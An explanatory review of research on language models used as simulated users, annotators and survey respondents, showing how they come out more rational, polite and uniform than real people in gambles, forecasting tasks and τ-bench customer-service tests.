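# Idealized simulated people as stand-ins for users, annotators and survey respondents

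## What simulated people are used for and what makes them idealized

A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given text. A simulated person is a language model prompted or trained to act or answer as a human would. A simulated user talks to an AI system that is being tested or trained. A simulated annotator rates or compares answers in place of a paid human rater. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that answer a survey in place of a human sample.

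A simulated person usually starts with a persona prompt, a text that tells the model which person to play. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, which lists characteristics such as age, gender and education, presents a situation, and asks how this type of person would respond. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts written as an interview in which the person states an age of 35 when asked. A richer version, the "digital twin", gives the model one real individual's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. In a conversation, the software also passes the whole exchange so far back to the model before each new turn, so a simulated customer can refer in the fifth message to something from the first.

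Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself through a further round of training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on individual answers from past experiments. They built a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments for this purpose.

### Four uses

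Developers use simulated people to test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a booking database. One task in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A simulated customer receives the goal and its constraints and asks for the flight over several turns. The agent searches for the flight and books it, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering and clinical diagnosis among the other fields that test agents this way.

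The second use of simulated people is to produce preference labels. Companies train assistants partly on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as the raters. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) drew 1,000 personas from a dataset built on US census statistics and simulated their preferences to train a proactive assistant. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), personas increasingly shape the data and feedback developers use to build language models, so distortions in the simulated people can pass into the products.

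A polling firm that wants opinions on immigration can write a thousand persona prompts that match the population's mix of ages, incomes and regions, then ask each simulated person the same question. Academic work on these "silicon samples" dates from the early 2020s, and established pollsters have since taken an interest. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, announces a partnership with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, to study how accurate and suitable such answers are.

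Policy simulation is used to estimate how people would respond to a change. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of whether people would respond to a carbon tax by driving less or by absorbing the cost. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) created a simulated population from census data, connected its members in a social network, and tried out public health measures against vaccine hesitancy. They present the work as an early exploration, not as policy guidance.

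Researchers use simulated people mostly to save money and time. Dubois and colleagues paid 6 dollars for 1,000 simulated annotations, a fiftieth of the price of human ones. Answers also arrive almost at once. Hullman and colleagues cite proposals to use simulated respondents for longer questionnaires, since they do not tire, and to represent elites and small minorities who are hard to recruit. A team can also reuse the same simulated raters to evaluate a later system, whereas a human study is hard to run twice in the same way. This works only while the underlying model stays available and unchanged, and Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice.

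### What "idealized" means

Simulated people are idealized if they differ from real people in a direction that some norm approves of, such as rationality, generosity, politeness or knowledge. Establishing this requires a comparison with real people to show the difference, and a norm stated independently of the data to show that the difference counts as an improvement. Behavioural scientists have long separated normative theories of how people should act from descriptive accounts of how they do act. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, apply this distinction to language models and warn that simulated voters and consumers may reflect "idealized rather than actual human behavior".

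Norms can conflict, so a claim of idealization has to name one. In a repeated game with a known last round, reasoning backwards from the end predicts no cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that last round, which is ideal behavior by a norm of generosity but not by a strict norm of self-interested rationality. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across four generations of OpenAI's models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's. Whether any of this behavior counts as idealized also depends on how often people cooperate in the same games.

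Simulated people can also be wrong in ways unrelated to a norm, such as showing too little variety. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared silicon samples with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and found that the silicon samples' answers varied less on every item. Overall variety can shrink even as differences between groups grow. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and portray some answers as nearly universal.

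A tilt towards some social groups is a separate matter, because a population that sounds too much like one group is unrepresentative but not better by any general standard. The evidence is mixed on which groups are simulated less accurately. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, while Bickley reports that a large *Nature* study of simulated experiments found some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. Which groups are favoured may well depend on the model and the questions.

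Finally, random error scatters in both directions and largely cancels in an average. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, simulated 391 British participants one by one as they read Reddit comments and revised their opinions. When given each person's real starting opinion, five of six models showed no overall lean in the final simulated opinions, but they still made errors about individuals. These errors were not purely random, since all the models changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, and by smaller steps. Other errors are systematic but follow no norm. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews work on "machine bias", in which simulated answers lean strongly one way and vary little within each topic, but the direction of the lean changes unpredictably from one topic to the next.

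### Level gap, spread ratio and effect gap

Three quantities help to keep these faults apart.

- Level gap: the simulated average of a behaviour minus the real average.
- Spread ratio: the variance among simulated people divided by the variance among real people. Below 1, disagreement has been lost.
- Effect gap: how much a change in circumstances moves the simulated average, minus how much it moves the real one.

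Suppose that 100 real people each have 20 dollars and may give some of it to a stranger. Forty give nothing, 40 give 5 dollars and 20 give 10. The mean is 4 dollars and the variance is 0.4 × 16 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 36 = 14. If all 100 simulated people give 5 dollars, the level gap is +1 and the spread ratio is 0. The simulated people are idealized by a norm of generosity, and they also all give the same amount. Nobody would notice either problem by looking at one simulated person, since 5 dollars is an ordinary gift.

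Now suppose everyone learns that the stranger has just lost a job, and each real person then gives 2 dollars more. The table adds this change and two other simulated samples. The level gap and spread ratio describe giving before the news.

| Simulated people | Level gap | Spread ratio | Effect gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 5 dollars, then 7 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| All give 4 dollars, then still 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
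| Same gifts as real people, then 4 dollars more each | 0 | 1 | +2 |

The simulated people in the top row get the average and the spread wrong but still predict the effect of the news exactly, because an error that is equal before and after cancels out. Those in the bottom row would pass any comparison with an ordinary survey but would then predict twice the real effect. A group tilt may not show up in any of the three numbers until a researcher computes the level gap for each group separately. The spread ratio compares variances, so figures given in standard deviations have to be squared first. The silicon samples in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* kept at most 24 percent of the real standard deviation on average, which corresponds to a spread ratio of about 0.06.

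The same separation occurs in real data. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. They compared the results with two ordinary regression models. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions, with an average error 1.07 times as large. But their error in predicting the effects of the interventions was 2.10 times as large, at 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points against 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The prompt that gave the most accurate individual answers, which a team tuning its simulation on survey answers alone would have chosen, increased the error about effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

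Simulated effects can also be in the right order but the wrong size. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large, by a factor of about two in Bickley's account. Such predictions may be good enough for choosing between two messages, but they are not good enough for deciding whether either is worth its cost. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a framework for validating synthetic research, therefore reports the signed difference between human and synthetic effects, which is the same measure as the effect gap.

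### Candidate causes

Simulated people often come out idealized, but it is less clear why. Four explanations recur, and some have better evidence than others.

Edited training text is the simplest of these, and it remains a conjecture. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, note that blog posts, news articles and books are edited in rounds that remove fallacies and mistakes, so a model may learn from text with fewer errors than people's actual thinking. They did not test this by training models on edited and unedited text.

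Training to be a helpful assistant is a much better supported explanation. A base model has only learned to continue text; post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows requests and gives answers people approve of. Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made the models worse at predicting what participants did, across model families and sizes. The average decline was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. Such results are one reason some researchers simulate people with base models, as *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) does. The results also suggest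 that edited text is not the whole explanation, since base models learn from that text too.

Shapira and colleagues provide some evidence on whether assistant training makes models idealize people or only predict them less well. They had 120 pairs of base and assistant models predict human decisions. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games of several rounds, where people bluff and retaliate. Assistants predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. A general loss of ability would not produce this pattern. In single-round games, the assistants' predictions also correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone (0.41, against 0.28 for base models). But people's own choices correlated with it at 0.62, so assistant training moved predictions towards the equilibrium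 without overshooting real people, at least in those games. For the longer games, the study measured how well predictions fit but not the direction of their errors, so it is plausible but inferred that the assistants erred towards normative behavior there.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show how the mechanism could work even if every answer and judgement comes from a person. In the standard mathematics of preference training, the best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The raters' reward for the answer is r, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the starting model already matches people, any reward that differs between answers moves it away from them. In the gift example, if the raters' taste multiplies the probability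 of 5 dollars by four and leaves the others alone, rescaling changes the shares from 40, 40 and 20 percent to about 18, 73 and 9 percent. The mean rises to 4.55 dollars and the variance falls to 6.6, so one cause produces both a level gap of +0.55 and a spread ratio of 0.47.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on human-written answers, weighting some answers more than others. The models fit unseen human answers less well whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers, and the fit fell at least as much when the researchers assigned the same weights at random. Unequal weighting by itself therefore explains why the models became less like people. The raters' preferences would have to explain why the models shifted towards approved behaviour.

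A third explanation is that the model cannot set aside what it knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of real and invented names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the persona had never heard of an item, the simulated people never claimed to know it when asked directly. But they still rated real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Among items with an unfavourable record, they rated the real ones 0.36 points lower when the question asked about a known hazard, as an informed person might. However, they rated real companies and organisations 0.44 points higher, which is the opposite of what knowledge of their record should produce. So there is good evidence of some leakage, but it is only partly linked to idealization. The study also had no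 human comparison, and people who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to a made-up word. Lee and colleagues suggest that leaked knowledge of the correct solution could make simulated customers unnaturally cooperative, but they did not test this.

The last possible cause of idealization is that the people who build and judge the simulations expect others to be rational. Psychologists have shown that people interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, even though their own often are not. Liu and colleagues, whose gamble experiments found that language models predict more rational choices than people make, also asked models to infer preferences from someone else's choices. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. It is conjecture that this habit causes idealization, but it plausibly could in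 two ways. Raters may reward answers that fit their expectations of a sensible person, and researchers may accept a simulation because it looks human to them. The second is already a practical concern. Hullman and colleagues found that some studies count agreement with economic theory as evidence of a good simulation and others ask human judges whether the output is believable, and an idealized person could do well by either measure.

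## Gambles: language models predict more rational choices than people make

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise. Expected value, the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, is 3,000 for the sure option and 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 for the gamble, so a person who maximizes expected value gambles. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered this choice in a 1979 study, most participants took the sure 3,000. A simulated sample in which everyone gambled would get the majority wrong, even though each simulated person could justify the choice by its higher expected value.

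Such caution is not necessarily irrational. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, allows each extra thousand to matter less than the one before. If the value of money grows with its square root, the sure 3,000 is worth 54.8 and the gamble only 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. But some choices violate expected utility theory too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) quotes another pair of questions from the 1979 study. In one, participants receive 1,000 and then choose between gaining 500 for sure and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the other, they receive 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, yet most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. A simulated person can therefore be "too rational" by following expected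 value too closely or by being too consistent, and studies differ in which of these they measure.

### Predicting 9,831 choices

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models predict people's choices between gambles. They took their human data from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems, each answered five times by at least 15 people. They kept the 9,831 problems that showed all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They gave the models three tasks: to predict which gamble one person would choose, to predict the proportion of people choosing each gamble, and to choose as a participant would. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought).

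The table gives the correlations for the first task. "Expected value" here means the rule of always taking the option with the higher expected value.

| | With expected value, answering at once | With expected value, chain-of-thought | With real choices, answering at once | With real choices, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
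| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated with expected value at 0.48, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's answers with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o gave a single answer, A or B, to each problem. If those answers and the higher-expected-value options were both evenly split between A and B, a correlation of 0.94 means that they matched in 97 percent of problems. If the human figure describes the option that most participants chose, the same calculation implies that the majority chose the higher expected value in about 74 percent of problems, 23 percentage points below GPT-4o's rate.

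Chain-of-thought prompting moved the models' predictions a little closer to people's choices and much closer to the choices that maximize expected value. It also made the predictions overconfident, which raised the average squared error against the real proportions for three of the four models tested with and without it (from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4-Turbo). A model that commits fully to one option has a large error when people are split. Repeating the question did not help, because on a random set of 1,000 problems the chain-of-thought answers were the same every time, even at a setting that normally lets answers vary. In a silicon sample built this way, every simulated person would make the same choice on a given gamble, so the spread ratio would be 0.

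Asking GPT-4o directly for the proportions reduced its squared error from 0.164 to 0.128 but did not improve its correlation with people's choices. When GPT-4o chose as a participant, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, about as strongly as its predictions about someone else did.

The answers given at once were noisy. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighed the probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them. In the opening example, ignoring them means treating 4,000 and nothing as equally likely. That values the gamble at 2,000 and favours the sure 3,000, so the prediction would be right, but only by accident.

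One weakness of the experiment is that the prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". That wording could have pushed the models towards expected value, and Liu and colleagues report no version without it. They did vary who was choosing. For men and women in three age groups, the correlation with expected value stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. (Another check, on the setting that controls randomness, lists only 0.54 for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought, but two of its figures are identical to those in the neighbouring comparison with people, so this is probably a copying error.)

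When the prompt named a monkey instead of a person, the correlation between the model's predictions and expected value fell to 0.87. The predictions' correlation with real human choices rose to 0.63, from between 0.53 and 0.55 for the human profiles. So the model could predict less rational choices, but it did not do so for people. Even the monkey predictions were still far more rational than people are, so prompting for a monkey does not fix the problem.

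### Working back from choices to wants

Forward modelling predicts a choice from what someone wants, and inverse modelling infers what someone wants from their choice. For inverse modelling, Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 study by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people saw which bag of candies someone had taken and judged how much that person liked one particular candy. Taking a single black candy over a bag of two other candies is strong evidence that someone likes black ones, whereas taking the only bag on offer is no evidence that they do.

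In a standard model, the observer assumes that the chooser is roughly rational. The probability of choosing option j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U_k) over the options, where U is the total worth of the items in an option. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible set of values by the probability of the choice given those values, and rescaling. Suppose ordinary candies are worth 1 and the black one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. Someone would choose the black candy over a bag of two ordinary ones with probability 0.27 if it were worth 1 and 0.73 if it were worth 3. After seeing that choice, the observer puts the chance that it is worth 3 at 73 percent. If the rejected bag held only one ordinary candy, the observer would put the chance at 64 percent.

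Jern's participants ranked 47 such choices almost exactly as this kind of model does, with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues had language models compare the same choices in pairs and built rankings from the results, which gave the 0.97 correlation between GPT-4o and people. When the items were electric shocks, which people want to avoid, human observers departed from the theory, and GPT-4o stayed closer to the observers. Its ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's and at no more than 0.74 with any of the rational models.

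The models' predictions thus resemble how people interpret others' choices more than how people choose, which would explain why idealized simulations convince human judges. A researcher who reads a simulated investor's transcript is doing the inverse task of looking for goals that make the decision sensible, and will readily accept a choice that has the higher expected value and a clear justification. The researcher might mistake a real participant's answers for a software fault if the participant took the sure 500 in one question and gambled in an equivalent one.

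The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to rate simulated gamblers or to predict the same 9,831 choices. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to risk neutrality, the point at which only expected value matters, than they are themselves. The models' errors are in the same direction, but nobody knows whether people's predictions would reach 97 percent.

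### Reasoning models and newer generations

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Most later studies have models choose for themselves instead of predicting what a person would choose, so they don't directly repeat these experiments. They are still a reasonable guide, since GPT-4o's results were nearly the same either way.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The correlation between choices and expected value was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because the study used just three basic pairs of gambles, picked to bring out departures from expected value. Comparisons between versions of the same open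 models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning is the part of post-training that mainly separates the two kinds of model, at least for gambles.

Using a conversational model does not solve the problem. The most human-like of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with people at only 0.42. The order of the options, and whether they were worded as gains or losses, also changed the conversational models' choices far more than people's. Changing the format helped more. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, all the leading models moved closer to people and further from expected value, though the reasoning models moved only moderately. The models may calculate more when they are given percentages.

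The instruction to maximize dollars does not seem to be needed either. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models with a "thinking" mode switched on maximized expected gains by default. In detailed tests, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure option to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value became higher, and it showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It was not always rational, however. When it chose between a gamble with even odds and one with unknown odds, it nearly always took the even odds, a preference that is common but weaker in people.

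The trend continues in the latest generation, with Claude Opus 5 as a clear exception. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and various sure amounts, to find the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. This indifference point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 was also largely insensitive to what was at stake and treated very different situations as the same arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the situation, but less stable. Its indifference point moved by up to 1.46 tokens with changes in presentation that left the gamble the same.

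That study measures distance from risk neutrality, so it does not show which model is most like people. Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 20 models on the individual-level tasks of *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle behavioural science, but those tasks cover much more than gambles.

A model can match people's average behavior without matching their individual choices. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as human participants, but its choices were significantly less noisy. The noise fell with each generation of OpenAI's models.

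*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models as simulated people on 16 effects that psychologists regard as biases and that had been measured in a real sample. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. One task tested probability matching. If a card is red 70 percent of the time, guessing red every time wins most often, but many people guess red only about 70 percent of the time. All the models chose the better strategy, compared with 30 percent of people, a level gap of 70 points. Overall accuracy across the study's tasks was still around 70 percent, so a high average can coexist with a large failure on a single task.

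Binz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on predicting people, with results on post-training from hundreds of experiments. Post-training reduced accuracy most in reasoning tasks, where people often rely on shortcuts, and in tasks about language. Adding a participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference to predictions about that individual. Lotteries may be a partial exception to the loss of accuracy, since assistants usually predicted those choices better than base models did in comparisons by Shapira and colleagues. The two results are compatible because, if the majority chooses the option with the higher expected value in about three out of four lotteries, a model that moves towards expected value can predict people better at first and still end up too rational.

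### Results that run the other way

Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but answered questions about beliefs more rationally. They put 16 classic questions from psychology to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical irrational human answer to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

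The result for beliefs has a precedent in a 2023 paper by Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Tauman Kalai, who used language models to rerun several human studies. They found that larger models could give unnaturally accurate answers where people's guesses vary, and called this hyper-accuracy distortion. Such simulated people are idealized in what they know, even if they never make a risky choice.

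The result for preferences is harder to reconcile with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who tested models from the same period. The two may differ because the 1979 questions are famous, and training text describes how people answer them. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve textbook solutions to well-known games. For a well-known bias, the textbook answer may be the human one. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to test simulations with new gambles instead of famous ones. The result also depends on the scoring. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it matched the most common human response, so a model that gave that response all 100 times would score perfectly even though its answers did not vary.

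In a more recent counterexample, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium product in 140,000 trials. Some prompts presented the purchase as a small treat, others as a practical one. The products and prices stayed the same, so a strictly consistent shopper would choose the same way in both cases. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented it as a treat. Consumer research reports an effect in the same direction for people. Chain-of-thought did not reliably weaken the effect and sometimes strengthened it.

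One theory says that these cues lead people to give less weight to price and more to quality. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the cues had this effect on the models, and found both changes in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. So although the models' choices moved in the human direction, it is risky to assume that they would respond like people to, say, a price rise.

Context also affects whether models calculate expected values. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that they did so far more often in civilian scenarios than in military ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still calculated frequently in the military scenarios, while GPT-4o rarely did in either. Testing a simulated person on gambles stated in dollars may therefore overstate how rational that person would be in other contexts.

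### Inventory orders and demand forecasts

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had 11 models repeat nine experiments from operations management, the study of how firms run supply chains, stock and queues, and compared the results with human data from a large replication project. In one experiment, participants choose how much of a product to order before they know the demand. People tend to order too few units of high-profit products and too many of low-profit ones, and nine of the 11 models did the same. Larger models generally did better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen reproduced the findings of seven of the nine experiments, while the 7-billion version reproduced those of only three.

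In experiments with a single decision-maker, models prompted to maximize profit made decisions that were on average closer to the optimum than people's. None of the models used a reasoning mode, so these results do not show how close to the optimum a reasoning model would come. The distribution of the models' answers often differed from that of people's answers, partly because the spread was different. Chain-of-thought made the distributions more similar in some experiments and less similar in others.

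Some of the failures were unrelated to excessive rationality. In an experiment on queues, some customers know whether a product is good, and others can only infer it from the waiting time. To those others, a long wait suggests a good product, and a very short wait suggests a bad one, as an empty restaurant does. None of the models reproduced both inferences. DeepSeek and the larger Qwen models made only the first, and the GPT models made only the second.

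Conclusions can depend heavily on the situation tested, as forecasting shows. Participants predicted the next day's demand from past figures, and Zhang and colleagues report how strongly they reacted to their latest error, where 0 means ignoring it. The best reaction is 0 in a stable market, where changes in demand are temporary, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where most changes last. The final column is the difference between the first two.

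| | Stable market | Unstable market | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reaction | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

In the stable market, all four models look more rational than people. In the unstable market, people react almost optimally and the models fall well short. A simpler description is that the models react too little in both markets, which is an improvement only where people overreact. For three of the four, the effect gap is also negative, meaning that moving from a stable to an unstable market changes their behaviour less than it changes people's. A company that used GPT-4 to simulate its forecasters would expect them to respond much too slowly to a lasting shift in demand.

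## Customer service: AI agents tested on simulated customers and on 451 people

A simulated customer affects how well the AI agent it talks to performs, so an unrealistic customer can mislead a company about its own product. Two research teams measured this problem by having both people and language models play the customer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test.

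### How τ-bench works

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

The simulated customer receives these wishes as a written instruction, which the agent never sees. The agent receives the shop's policy and its tools for looking up and changing records. After the conversation, a program checks that the final database matches the only version accepted as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the task required, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

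There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The score depends on the customer as well as the agent. If the customer in the example forgets to mention the fallback, the agent may leave the whole order unchanged, and the program will record a failure.

Later tests also use simulated customers. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench adds technical-support tasks in which the customer can use tools too. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers several service industries.

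### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues kept the tasks, the automatic check and the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) the same and changed only the customer. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat window and rated the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. Four of these were specialised models, trained to imitate users or to behave like people.

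The comparison covers communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The table shows some of the largest differences between people and GPT-4o, as percentages of the customer's turns.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite words such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
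| Switching to another request or approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

The first two rows show idealized behaviour by ordinary norms of courtesy and clarity, but the third does not, because hedging about a simple exchange isn't something people admire in a customer. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, showed the opposite pattern, using words of certainty in 10.6 percent of turns, compared with 1.0 percent for people. It also gave more order numbers, email addresses and similar details, with 4.8 per turn compared with 2.6 for people.

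Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulators lack realistic frustration, but the evidence is weaker. They counted emotional and accusing words over all turns, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini used emotional words in 1.3 percent of turns, the same rate as people. It switched approach in 8 percent of turns, compared with 12 percent for people.

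In one of their examples, a customer returns an air purifier. The person typed short fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. Some of this difference may be chance, because both gave the agent the same name and postcode at the start, but the agent ran into an authentication error only with the person.

The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 percent with the most favourable ones, 14.2 points higher than with people. Zhou and colleagues infer that simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and spare the agent the difficult parts of the job.

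However, the agent did worse with all four specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complex instructions, which is plausible because UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. If so, a lower success rate for the agent does not prove that the simulated customer is more realistic.

### Ratings of the agent

Simulated customers can also grade the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants, about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for human-likeness and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for whether the customer would use the agent again. Its overall scores were higher by 18 percent of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

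GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people, by 0.15 steps, in rating whether the agent had completed the task. A company that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much customers like its agent, but not how often they think it succeeds. Part of the gap may also arise because people rated conversations they had taken part in, while GPT-5.1 rated them as an onlooker. The study did not test this, since it had no people rate other people's conversations.

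### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons into a single score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 are the scores for the four dimensions of behaviour, and Eval measures how closely the model's ratings match people's. ECE is the calibration error, the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over groups of similarly difficult tasks.

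Each dimension's score is the average of the scores for several behaviours. If a behaviour has the value M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns.

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, which averaged 76.0 across six scores. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another in the same way, the average was 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models in the study, scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

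The index measures how far simulated customers are from real people, but not whether they are idealized. A rude simulator that was polite in only 4.8 percent of turns would get the same politeness score as GPT-4o. The index also combines qualities that matter for different purposes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people, but its unusual style lowered its index to 60.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher, at 62.1, despite a calibration error of 33.9 points. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed should prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated customer.

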